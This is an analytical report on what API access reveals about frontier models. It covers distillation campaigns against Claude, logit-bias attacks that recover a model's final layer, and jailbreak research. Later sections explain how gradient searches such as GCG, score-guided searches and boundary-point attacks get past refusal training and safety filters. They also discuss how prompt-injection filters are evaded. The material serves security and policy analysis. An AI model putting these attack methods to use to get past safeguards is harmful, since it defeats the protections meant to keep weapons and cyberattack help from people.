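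China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures. At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had also called distillation a standard way to develop AI. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

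### Does copying explain how close Chinese models are?

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The gap in computing power is a strong argument for the official's view. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, combined. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Something must be making up for the shortfall in computing, and distillation is plausibly part of it, because a company that buys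 answers from Claude is in effect renting the computers that produced them.

Changes in the gap over time fit the official's view less well. On Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, the American lead shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. According to the agencies, distillation campaigns were spreading while the lead grew. This does not refute the official's view, because American companies may have sped up. SCSP itself warns that converging benchmark scores do not show why the gap narrowed.

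Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax come to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, far more than the 20 billion in the comparable training set for Olmo 3. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model, though Interconnects also reports cases where a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. He concluded in February that distillation was not a crucial factor in what these companies could do.

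He later judged distillation even less important, arguing that reinforcement learning now produces a growing share of a model's ability. The student model has to make its own attempts at each task, so a company cannot buy them from a competitor, and generating them takes most of the computing. In his view, distilled examples give a model its first grasp of a new field, such as research-level physics, and long further training develops the rest of its ability. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the same case from a developer's experience. Zyphra distils because it is cheaper and less trouble than paying human experts, and the researcher suspects that Chinese companies do so for the same reason and could hire experts at home if they had to.

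An experiment in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this on a small scale. Researchers trained Qwen models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on a larger model's reasoning. They gave the larger model up to 64 attempts at each question and kept one correct answer. The best version raised the Qwen models' average accuracy by about one point, but they still scored below models trained with reinforcement learning instead.

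Anthropic reports that the campaigns also produced material for reinforcement learning, including tens of thousands of practice tasks, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. Lambert replies that the number of graded samples was very small. He also disputes the advisory's claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, because he thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect.

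Nobody seems to have published how much a model as capable as these companies' gains per million examples, which would settle the argument. To find out, someone would have to train one strong student model with a million exchanges from Claude and an identical one without them, give both the same reinforcement learning, and compare them. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and the small Qwen models, which researchers tested mainly on mathematics, are far smaller than these companies' leading models. Kratsios argued, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves. That suggests a cruder test. If distillation is the main reason the gap is small, better defences should widen it.

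The evidence so far favours the view that copying is one of several factors behind the abilities of Chinese models. It probably saves companies months in areas where they are behind, which is worth a lot commercially, but no one has shown that it accounts for most of what these models can do.

### Hiding the reasoning

Google at first let users read Gemini's reasoning but quickly hid it, which Lambert thinks was probably for fear of distillation. Several developers now show only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. This reduces what a copier gains from each query but doesn't eliminate it. In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries than from full traces but still improved noticeably, while answers alone were generally less useful. Copiers can also recover some of the hidden reasoning with prompts that get a model to write it out again, and Anthropic has built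 classifiers to detect such prompts.

Some researchers propose showing a model's reasoning but altering it so that other models learn less from it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a second step rewrites the teacher's traces, and two already capable students did worse after training on them. Instructing the teacher to write in dense, technical language had almost no effect, as students stayed within 3 per cent of those trained on clean traces. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) avoids the need for an extra model to rewrite the traces. It changes the teacher's activations so that the teacher writes in one of four awkward styles, such as heavy jargon or reasoning full of dead ends.

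These defences break easily once the student goes through reinforcement learning, according to the September paper on the subject. Every large developer now uses reinforcement learning, so a defence that lowers a student's score straight after distillation may leave its final score much the same.

Hiding a model's reasoning hurts researchers more than it hurts customers. Some prominent early research on reasoning models used Gemini's visible traces, which outsiders can no longer collect. They also cannot repeat Apollo Research's experiment on o3, which depended on the raw chain of thought. A developer can still show the reasoning to chosen evaluators, as four companies did for METR, but a university group without such an agreement sees only the summary and cannot check what it leaves out.

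The agencies' advice could harm researchers more. They recommend quietly reducing the quality of answers to accounts suspected of distillation, for example by giving shallower reasoning, because a distiller who knew about the change would move to another account. They say developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the change. But the developer has to recognise them first, and a benchmark run can look much like a distillation campaign, with thousands of similar prompts on one narrow skill. A researcher who had not registered could publish low scores without knowing that the developer had degraded the model's answers.

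### Volume matters more than depth

The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. The accounts in the Alibaba campaign averaged around 26 exchanges a day over its 45 days. The rate must have been higher for accounts that Anthropic didn't close early, but even several times that rate would be normal for a programmer using Claude all day. Limiting each account's usage therefore does little unless the developer can tell which accounts belong together.

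The companies did not need unusual access either, since anyone can buy at least one of the kinds they used. CISA's announcement, reprinted in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, lists APIs, cloud providers, resellers and shared premium subscriptions among the routes they used.

Deeper access makes each exchange more useful for copying a model, but the number of exchanges can matter far more. An evaluator who sends 10,000 prompts and reads the raw reasoning behind every answer collects less than a thousandth as many exchanges as MiniMax did. A tier system that puts the strictest controls on this evaluator and treats anonymous bulk querying as the lowest risk therefore ranks the two in the wrong order for copying. That order may still be right for misuse, because a single answer can do harm.

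Controls on volume would need to track each customer across accounts. The agencies ask model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see, but SecureWorld says competing AI companies have no established way to share that much information. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes a technical defense against copiers who send rewordings of one question through many accounts to collect independent answers. The method cut one student model's gain on GSM8K from 29.8 points to 11.2 and the other's from 49.5 to 35.1. These measures would mainly hinder broad copying, since the Shanghai researchers needed only about 5,000 answers for their project. Lambert doubts that anyone can stop distillation while the best models are sold through an API, and he doesn't expect any leading company to withdraw them soon.

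## Token probabilities and logit bias

With log-probabilities and logit bias together, an outsider can calculate some of a model's actual weights, whereas distillation only produces a student that imitates the model. Two research groups discovered this independently in early 2024, using models that OpenAI was then selling, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer return log-probabilities, which closed a small leak but also removed a useful research tool.

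### Why logits reveal a model's width

Just before it produces logits, a model holds a list of h activations for the last token, called the hidden vector, g. The number h is the model's width. The final layer is a fixed matrix, W, with one row of h weights for every token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each weight in that token's row by the matching entry of g and adds the products, so the logits are W·g. A large model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its 100,000 logits depend on only 4,096 numbers and cannot all vary independently.

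Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five cities and h = 2.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, g = (1, 1) | Prompt B, g = (1, −1) | Prompt C, g = (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Sydney | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Melbourne | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Perth | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Hobart | −1, 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can test whether the column for prompt C is a mixture of the other two, x times column A plus y times column B. The Canberra row requires 3x + y = 7 and the Sydney row requires 2x = 4, so x = 2 and y = 1. With those values, the mixture gives 2 for Melbourne, 1 for Perth and −3 for Hobart, which all match column C. A fourth prompt's column would also be a mixture of columns A and B, because any pair of numbers is a mixture of (1, 1) and (1, −1).

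The table's rank is the number of columns that are not mixtures of earlier columns. Here it stays at 2 however many prompts the outsider tries. With a real model, nearly every new prompt raises the rank by one until it reaches the model's width, h, so the outsider can find the width by measuring where the rank stops growing. Log-probabilities differ from logits by a constant in each column. Subtracting each column's average removes that constant and leaves the mixtures intact.

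Computers round their numbers, so every new column differs slightly from a perfect mixture. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, dealt with this by calculating singular values, which measure how far the columns spread in each independent direction. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, about 2,048 of these values were large and the rest were close to zero. The method came within one of the true width for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because that model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

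The same logits also give W, but not uniquely, because different matrices and hidden vectors can have the same product. In the toy model, doubling the first weight in every row and halving the first entry of every hidden vector leaves every logit unchanged. Canberra's logit for prompt A, for example, becomes 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1, which is still 3. In general, for any invertible h-by-h matrix G, the pair W·G and G⁻¹·g gives the same logits as W and g. An outsider therefore recovers W·G without knowing G. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for a transformer of the usual design, no one can determine G from logits alone.

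### What the attacks cost

The attack needs logits for thousands of tokens, but the APIs of 2024 showed only the few most likely, five in OpenAI's case. Logit bias made it possible to recover the others. Suppose the toy API shows only the top two tokens for prompt A, Canberra with a logit of 3 and Sydney with 2. A bias of 10 on Hobart raises its logit from −1 to 9, so Hobart appears in the list, 6 above Canberra. Subtracting the 10 shows that Hobart's true logit is 4 below Canberra's.

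Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths they recovered were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
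| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the actual layers of Ada and Babbage for under $20 in total, then deleted the data. Their abstract's figure of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo is an estimate for the Instruct version. They never extracted that model's layer, to protect the weights, and they kept its width secret at OpenAI's request.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the undisclosed hidden width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of token probabilities and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which put the width at no more than about 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would inflate the count.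 Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used a similar number for each token. Only the upper limit was measured, and OpenAI has not publicly confirmed any of these figures.

The attack is cheaper with log-probabilities but doesn't require them. With logit bias alone, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias needed shows how far the token's score was below that of the model's original choice. Carlini and colleagues estimated that also having log-probabilities cuts the cost by a factor of ten. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $16,384 without log-probabilities. With them, it would cost $410 to $2,724, depending on how consistent the API's answers are.

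Neither group knew of a way to do it without logit bias. Log-probabilities for the top few tokens show a different handful of logits for each prompt, which is not enough to fill in the table.

### How much of the model this is

The final layer has one weight for each pair of token and hidden entry, so its size is the vocabulary size times the width. Carlini and colleagues report both numbers for the LLaMA models, and Finlayson's group later reported them for the other two models below. Each share is the layer's size divided by the model's advertised parameter count.

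| Model | Width | Vocabulary | Weights in the final layer | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 50,304 | 26 million | 37% |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 32,000 | 131 million | 1.9% |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 32,000 | 262 million | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 128,256 | 1.05 billion | 1.5% |

The layer is a large part of a tiny model because most of a tiny model's parameters represent its vocabulary. In models of the size that companies sell, the layer is at most one or two per cent of the parameters, and the attacker doesn't fully recover it because the matrix G remains unknown. G has h² entries, which for LLaMA 65B is 67 million numbers, about a quarter as many as the layer contains.

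The other 98 or 99 per cent of the weights produce the hidden vector that the final layer takes as input, so an attacker who has only W·G cannot generate text. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, and left open whether such attacks could ever threaten a developer more than distillation does. A competitor does learn the model's width, which hints at its total size. The layer might also help with other attacks, though nobody has shown that it does.

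### Attempts to go further

Carlini and colleagues knew of no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the final layer, because the earlier layers are not simple multiplications and the rank argument fails for them. Researchers have since learned more about the final layer but do not seem to have published a way to extract the earlier ones.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses the fact that nearly all current models normalise the hidden vector, scaling it to a fixed length before the final multiplication. In the toy model, every hidden vector would then lie on a circle, and W would stretch the circle into an ellipse. An outsider with enough logits can fit that ellipse and work out how W stretches and tilts the circle. This narrows G down to a rotation or reflection, since those leave a circle unchanged.

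The method recovers only the final layer, and it scales badly. It worked on a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64, but the number of outputs needed grows with the square of the width, and the time to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power. Finlayson and colleagues estimated $150,699 in API fees for GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. Fitting the ellipse for a model of that size would take thousands of years on their 64 processors, though they warn that this is a loose extrapolation.

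A newer attack needs far less data but reveals less about the model. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, presented in 2026 by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, showed that 20 log-probabilities from a single API call reveal how precisely a model stores its logits. Computers can store numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. Suppose a model stores logits in steps of 0.25, and three of them are 3.25, 2.00 and 0.50. The log-probabilities are −0.3004, −1.5504 and −3.0504, but the gaps between them are 1.25 and 1.50, exact multiples of 0.25. Real formats have steps that change with the size of the number, so the attack looks for a constant that, when added to all 20 values, puts them back on a coarse grid. The odds of that happening by accident are about one in 10³⁰ for the 16-bit format that many developers use.

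The results suggest that OpenAI moved from 32-bit logits in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 16-bit logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits. Nobody outside the companies can confirm this, and it applies only to the logits, since other parts of a model may use other formats. The blog post *precision extraction* calls the leak relatively minor and points out that adding a little random noise to the log-probabilities would stop it.

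Log-probabilities can also reveal the hidden instructions that businesses usually add to every prompt when they build products on someone else's model. These instructions shift the probabilities of the next token in a characteristic way, and researchers have trained models to recover the hidden text from the probabilities. Attackers can also try to extract the instructions from ordinary replies, so log-probabilities improve an existing attack, much as they do for distillation and the search for jailbreaks.

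### What the APIs show now

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before they published, and OpenAI and Google altered their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. In March 2024, users noticed that OpenAI had begun returning log-probabilities calculated before the bias, so adding a bias no longer revealed a hidden token's score. Carlini and colleagues suggested a similar defence, which was to refuse requests that use both logit bias and log-probabilities. They also suggested adding noise to the logits and replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens.

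The companies have since gone further and withdrawn log-probabilities from their newest models. OpenAI still documents logit bias and log-probabilities, with up to 20 log-probabilities for each token, but support depends on the model. A post in the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the GPT-5 series error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dates the restriction to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from low to max and no way to turn reasoning off, so the restriction presumably applies to that model too.

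Google first limited how many requests with log-probabilities a customer could make in a day, as an error message in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* shows. It later removed log-probabilities from Gemini 3. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug, and the reply was that the system was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". Anthropic's API ignores requests for log-probabilities and logit bias, according to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's guide for customers whose software was written for OpenAI.

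Smaller suppliers share log-probabilities more freely. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a test request to every model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' APIs. Of the 710 models that answered, 164 returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities. These included all of xAI's models and many open-weight models, whose final layers anyone can download.

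Zhang and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to the known weaknesses of log-probabilities. OpenAI's error message and the reply on Google's forum give no reason, and fear of distillation would explain the change equally well. Removing logit bias and keeping log-probabilities would have protected the final layer better than the reverse. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who tested OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest reports that it accepted logit bias and refused log-probabilities. In principle, this still allows the slower attack that uses bias alone, although nobody seems to have reported trying it on that model. Offering 20 log-probabilities without logit bias would have blocked every known way of recovering the layer, but it would also have removed a feature that some customers use to keep a model to a fixed format or to block unwanted words.

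### What researchers lose

An evaluator needs about 1,900 sampled answers to estimate the 0.26 probability of "Sydney" with a standard error of one percentage point. With log-probabilities, the evaluator gets the exact figure from one request.

The difference is larger for rare outcomes, which matter most in safety testing. If a model produces a particular dangerous passage once in 100,000 tries, a tester who samples 1,000 replies has a 99 per cent chance of never seeing it. A tester who can get the probability of each token in a given text can score the passage directly by adding up the logarithms of those probabilities. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) used this method to test whether models had memorised books. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so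 a tester would need nearly 200 tries on average to see it once. Scoring it takes a single pass through the model and less compute than generating the text once. The score covers only the wording that the tester supplies, and a model can give the same dangerous advice in many other words.

Scoring a supplied text requires log-probabilities for the input, which commercial APIs rarely provide. OpenAI's API did until 2023, when the company stopped customers from combining the two settings needed to get them. The book study used open-weight models, for which researchers can calculate these values themselves. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes this kind of measurement as a standard way to test language models, so closed models that don't support it are harder to compare with open ones.

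Log-probabilities also help outsiders notice when a company changes a model without announcing it. This matters for safety because a test result applies only to the model that the evaluators tested. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2024 that the set of all linear combinations of a model's logit vectors works like a fingerprint, since another model, or even the same model after a little more training, has a different set. If the logits change but still fit the old fingerprint, the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the fingerprint changes too, the company has probably retrained the final layer as well. They thought this benefit outweighed the harm to companies, because knowing a model's width does not help a competitor build a better one.

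Their 2025 work on ellipses offers a fingerprint that is harder to forge. An outsider can imitate the older fingerprint after a modest number of queries, but forging logits that lie on a large model's ellipse would require fitting the ellipse first, at the costs given above. A company could give the ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the company denied producing it, the third party could check whether the log-probabilities lay on the company's ellipse. The scheme works only if the user received the log-probabilities, which most leading models no longer provide.

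Chauvin and colleagues showed that detecting a change to a model takes much less. They sent a model the single letter "x", asked for one token back with its log-probabilities, and repeated this to average out small random variations. They compared the method with two alternatives on 290 altered versions of five open models. Accuracy ranges from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect detection), and the price is for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's rates.

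| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

In tests that deleted some of a model's weights, log-probabilities reliably revealed the loss of one weight in 1,024, while comparing text worked reliably only when half the weights were deleted. No method was good at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute and makes very small changes to the weights. An evaluator therefore couldn't rely on log-probabilities to find every kind of tampering.

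They then monitored 189 models from 10 suppliers for more than four months and found 37 probable changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. None of the 19 OpenAI models they followed appeared to change. Two suppliers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details and two others did not reply, so the researchers could not confirm what had happened in any of these cases. A new graphics card or a software update can also shift the numbers, and the method cannot distinguish those shifts from ones caused by a new model.

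This kind of monitoring needs only the top few log-probabilities and no logit bias, so it would still work on an API designed to protect the final layer. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tries to detect changes without log-probabilities, using the first token of a model's ordinary replies, which any customer can see.

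## Gradients and automatically optimised jailbreaks

Log-probabilities can help an attacker find jailbreaks, because they show how close a failed prompt came to working. Gradients also show which change to try next. How much risk either adds depends on how hard jailbreaks are to find without it.

### What attackers achieve with text alone

Safety testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a range of harmful requests. By December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found one in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get past one leading system's protections against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. For a system released six months later, they needed more than seven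 hours and a new attack. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into safeguards. In its data, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI later took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

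Automated attacks can be much cheaper. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They collected 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources, and used software to combine them at random. They counted a combination as universal if it worked more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five areas, covering cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon. They also tried 500 combinations that experts had put together.

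| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Estimated cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |

The $14,000, from FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound for this kind of search only. Timm and colleagues excluded all attacks that adapt to the target's responses, including gradient attacks and the strongest text-only ones. They also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which AISI jailbroke in six hours, although OpenAI's updates may explain the difference. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government had restricted Claude Fable 5 a month earlier, within days of its release, because of a cybersecurity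 jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak.

The best-defended systems rely on filters as well as refusal training. Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are models trained to recognise exchanges about weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe contests in which Anthropic paid people to break successive versions. Four attacks on the older version got answers to all eight target questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, after an average of 27 hours' work each. One attack did the same against a redesigned version, after 100 hours. Against the final version, more than 1,700 hours of attempts produced no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail. Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic, but they also report that experts outside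 the contest found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

Some jailbreaks that get past a filter also make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks that hid the request and disguised the reply cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other. AISI's jailbreaks kept nearly all of the model's accuracy.

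### Automated attacks without scores or gradients

In February 2026, AISI showed that software can break these filters with even less information than an ordinary reply contains. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) used a program that learned only whether the filter had blocked each query. The program produced universal jailbreaks for the filters protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for the input filter protecting GPT-5.

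| Filter | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 660,000 | $330 |
| OpenAI's input filter, on GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 |

Davies and colleagues needed only one harmful question to develop an attack that also worked on questions the program had never tried. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they knew of no earlier automated attack of this kind to succeed against these filters.

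The cost in the table leaves out two large items, skill and accounts. An attacker would need skill because the method took months of research and Davies and colleagues withheld some details. Hundreds of thousands of queries also trigger many flags, and the companies had exempted AISI's accounts from bans. If the filter flagged half of the 660,000 queries and Anthropic closed each account after 50 flags, the attacker would use up 6,600 accounts. A lone criminal would struggle to get that many, but the operators whom Anthropic accused in February 2026 of distilling Claude had about 24,000.

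### How a gradient guides the search

Andy Zou and colleagues published the best-known gradient attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023. It adds a short string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing the string until the model complies. The finished string usually looks like gibberish.

Optimising a jailbreak string is difficult because there are so many possible changes. With a string of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 2 million ways to replace a single token. An attacker without gradients would have to run the model 2 million times to compare them all, then repeat this for the next change. A gradient gives a rough estimate of the effect of all 2 million replacements at once.

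Suppose, for simplicity, that each token's embedding has only two numbers. An attacker wants the model to answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, and the attack string contains a token with the embedding (1, 0). One backward calculation gives the gradient of the score for "Sydney" with respect to that embedding, say (0.5, −1). Raising the first number by a small amount raises the score by half that amount, while raising the second by a small amount lowers the score by the same amount. The attacker estimates the effect of replacing the token by multiplying each change in the embedding by the matching gradient entry and adding the results.

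| Replacement | Embedding | Change from (1, 0) | Estimated effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | +1.0 |
| Token B | (1, −2) | (0, −2) | +2.0 |
| Token C | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.5 |

Token B looks best, so the attacker tries it first. But the estimates are accurate only for very small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. So token B may do nothing or make things worse. The attacker therefore has to run the model on a selection of promising replacements, keep the best one and calculate a new gradient.

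This makes the search possible but slow. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note that GCG takes about 256,000 queries to produce one 20-token string. They describe current gradient attacks as unreliable and say that expert humans routinely do better than the automated attacks published so far.

### Scores without gradients

An attacker who sees log-probabilities but no gradients doesn't know which replacement to try, but can tell at once whether a replacement helped. If a change to the prompt raises the probability of the wanted answer from one in a million to one in 100,000, the log-probability rises from −13.8 to −11.5. An attacker who sees only text would probably notice no difference.

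Commercial APIs help attackers less than this suggests. Some still return log-probabilities, but only for a few tokens, and a one-in-a-million token is unlikely to be among them. Attackers who see only text can also produce a substitute for the missing score. Nasr and colleagues built an automated search in which one model proposed attacks and another graded how well each worked. These grades are cruder than log-probabilities, but the program can still use them to keep the more effective attacks.

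A filter's confidence score may be more useful to an attacker than the model's own score. Nasr and colleagues ran their automated search against four filters designed to catch prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in an email or web page for a model to follow. After each attempt, the search received the filter's confidence score as well as its decision. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of the filters, including Google's Model Armor, and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. They did not report a run without the scores, so the scores' contribution is unknown. But human contestants, who saw the model's reasoning and actions and learned whether each attack had worked, matched or exceeded the automated results.

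Davies and colleagues point out that filters such as Anthropic's return no score. Withholding the score is an easy precaution, but their attack shows that it doesn't stop a patient attacker.

### Comparing access on the same target

A direct way to measure what gradients add is to attack the same target with and without them. Nasr and colleagues did this once, while breaking 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

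They used gradients to attack RPO, an optimised piece of text that developers add to the prompt to make the model resist jailbreaks. They also attacked RPO with reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model wrote a prompt, received the reply and a score based on it, tried again, and was trained further on its successes. Two more pairs of results also keep the targets the same but change something else about the attacker.

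| Target | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Gradients | 96% |
| RPO | Reinforcement learning, without gradients | 98% |
| MELON, a defence against prompt injection | Search that knew nothing of the defence | 76% |
| MELON | Search that knew how the defence worked | 95% |
| A selection of defences and tasks | Automated search | 69% |
| The same selection | Human contestants, taken together | 100% |

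Gradients added nothing against RPO. Knowing how MELON worked added 19 points, which suggests that a developer should guard the design of its defences at least as carefully as its gradients. The human figure overstates what a typical participant could do, because more than 500 people took part and the table counts a task as broken if any of them succeeded.

The RPO comparison is weak evidence about how much attacks cost. Nasr and colleagues gave every attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Two attacks that both succeed nearly 100 per cent of the time can differ greatly in cost, and a cheaper attack matters most to someone with little money. The targets were also too weak for gradients to show an advantage. A better test would use a model that withstands text attacks for hundreds of hours and give the same budget to three equally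 skilled teams, one with access to text, one to scores and one to gradients. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Borrowing gradients from an open model

Anyone can calculate gradients on an open-weight model at home. If a jailbreak string optimised on such a model also worked on Claude or GPT, attackers would already have most of what gradient access to those models could give them, and no company could monitor their search.

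Transfer of this kind worked on older chatbots. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimised a string on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and the string succeeded 82 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Success rates on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash were higher than those of earlier methods but still low.

Newer tests show that strings transfer mainly between models of the same family. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took prompt injections that had succeeded on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tried them on seven other models. They worked 24 to 30 per cent of the time on Qwen3-235B, a much larger model in the same family, and about 22 per cent of the time on a version of that model trained to reason at length. They largely failed on models from other families. The partial exception was Google's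 Gemini 2.5 Flash, where strings written for a single task worked 1.9 per cent of the time and strings meant to work on many tasks worked 7.7 per cent.

Even a small change to a model can stop optimised strings from transferring between the old and new versions. *Snare* (2026) used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, to protect open models against such strings. Strings made for the original model then failed on the adapted one, and strings made for the adapted model failed on the original. Because the adaptation was itself a defence, an ordinary update might disrupt strings less.

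The choice of source model also affects transfer. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on strings optimised against three open models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, and tested its output on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In the same comparison, an older method's success on GPT-4o varied widely depending on which open models had supplied its strings. *SALSA* concludes that optimised strings share a structure that is not specific to one query, which would explain why they transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more specific explanation, finding that the best predictor of transfer was how far a string shifts a model's activations away from the pattern associated with refusing.

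However, the description of CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions jailbreaks that testers found on small open models and that "transferred straight to frontier systems". It gives no figures. The claim is easier to reconcile with the experiments if those jailbreaks were written in ordinary language, because a gibberish string has no underlying idea to adapt to another model. Timm and colleagues found that the idea behind a published jailbreak can be adapted to other models even after companies have blocked the original wording.

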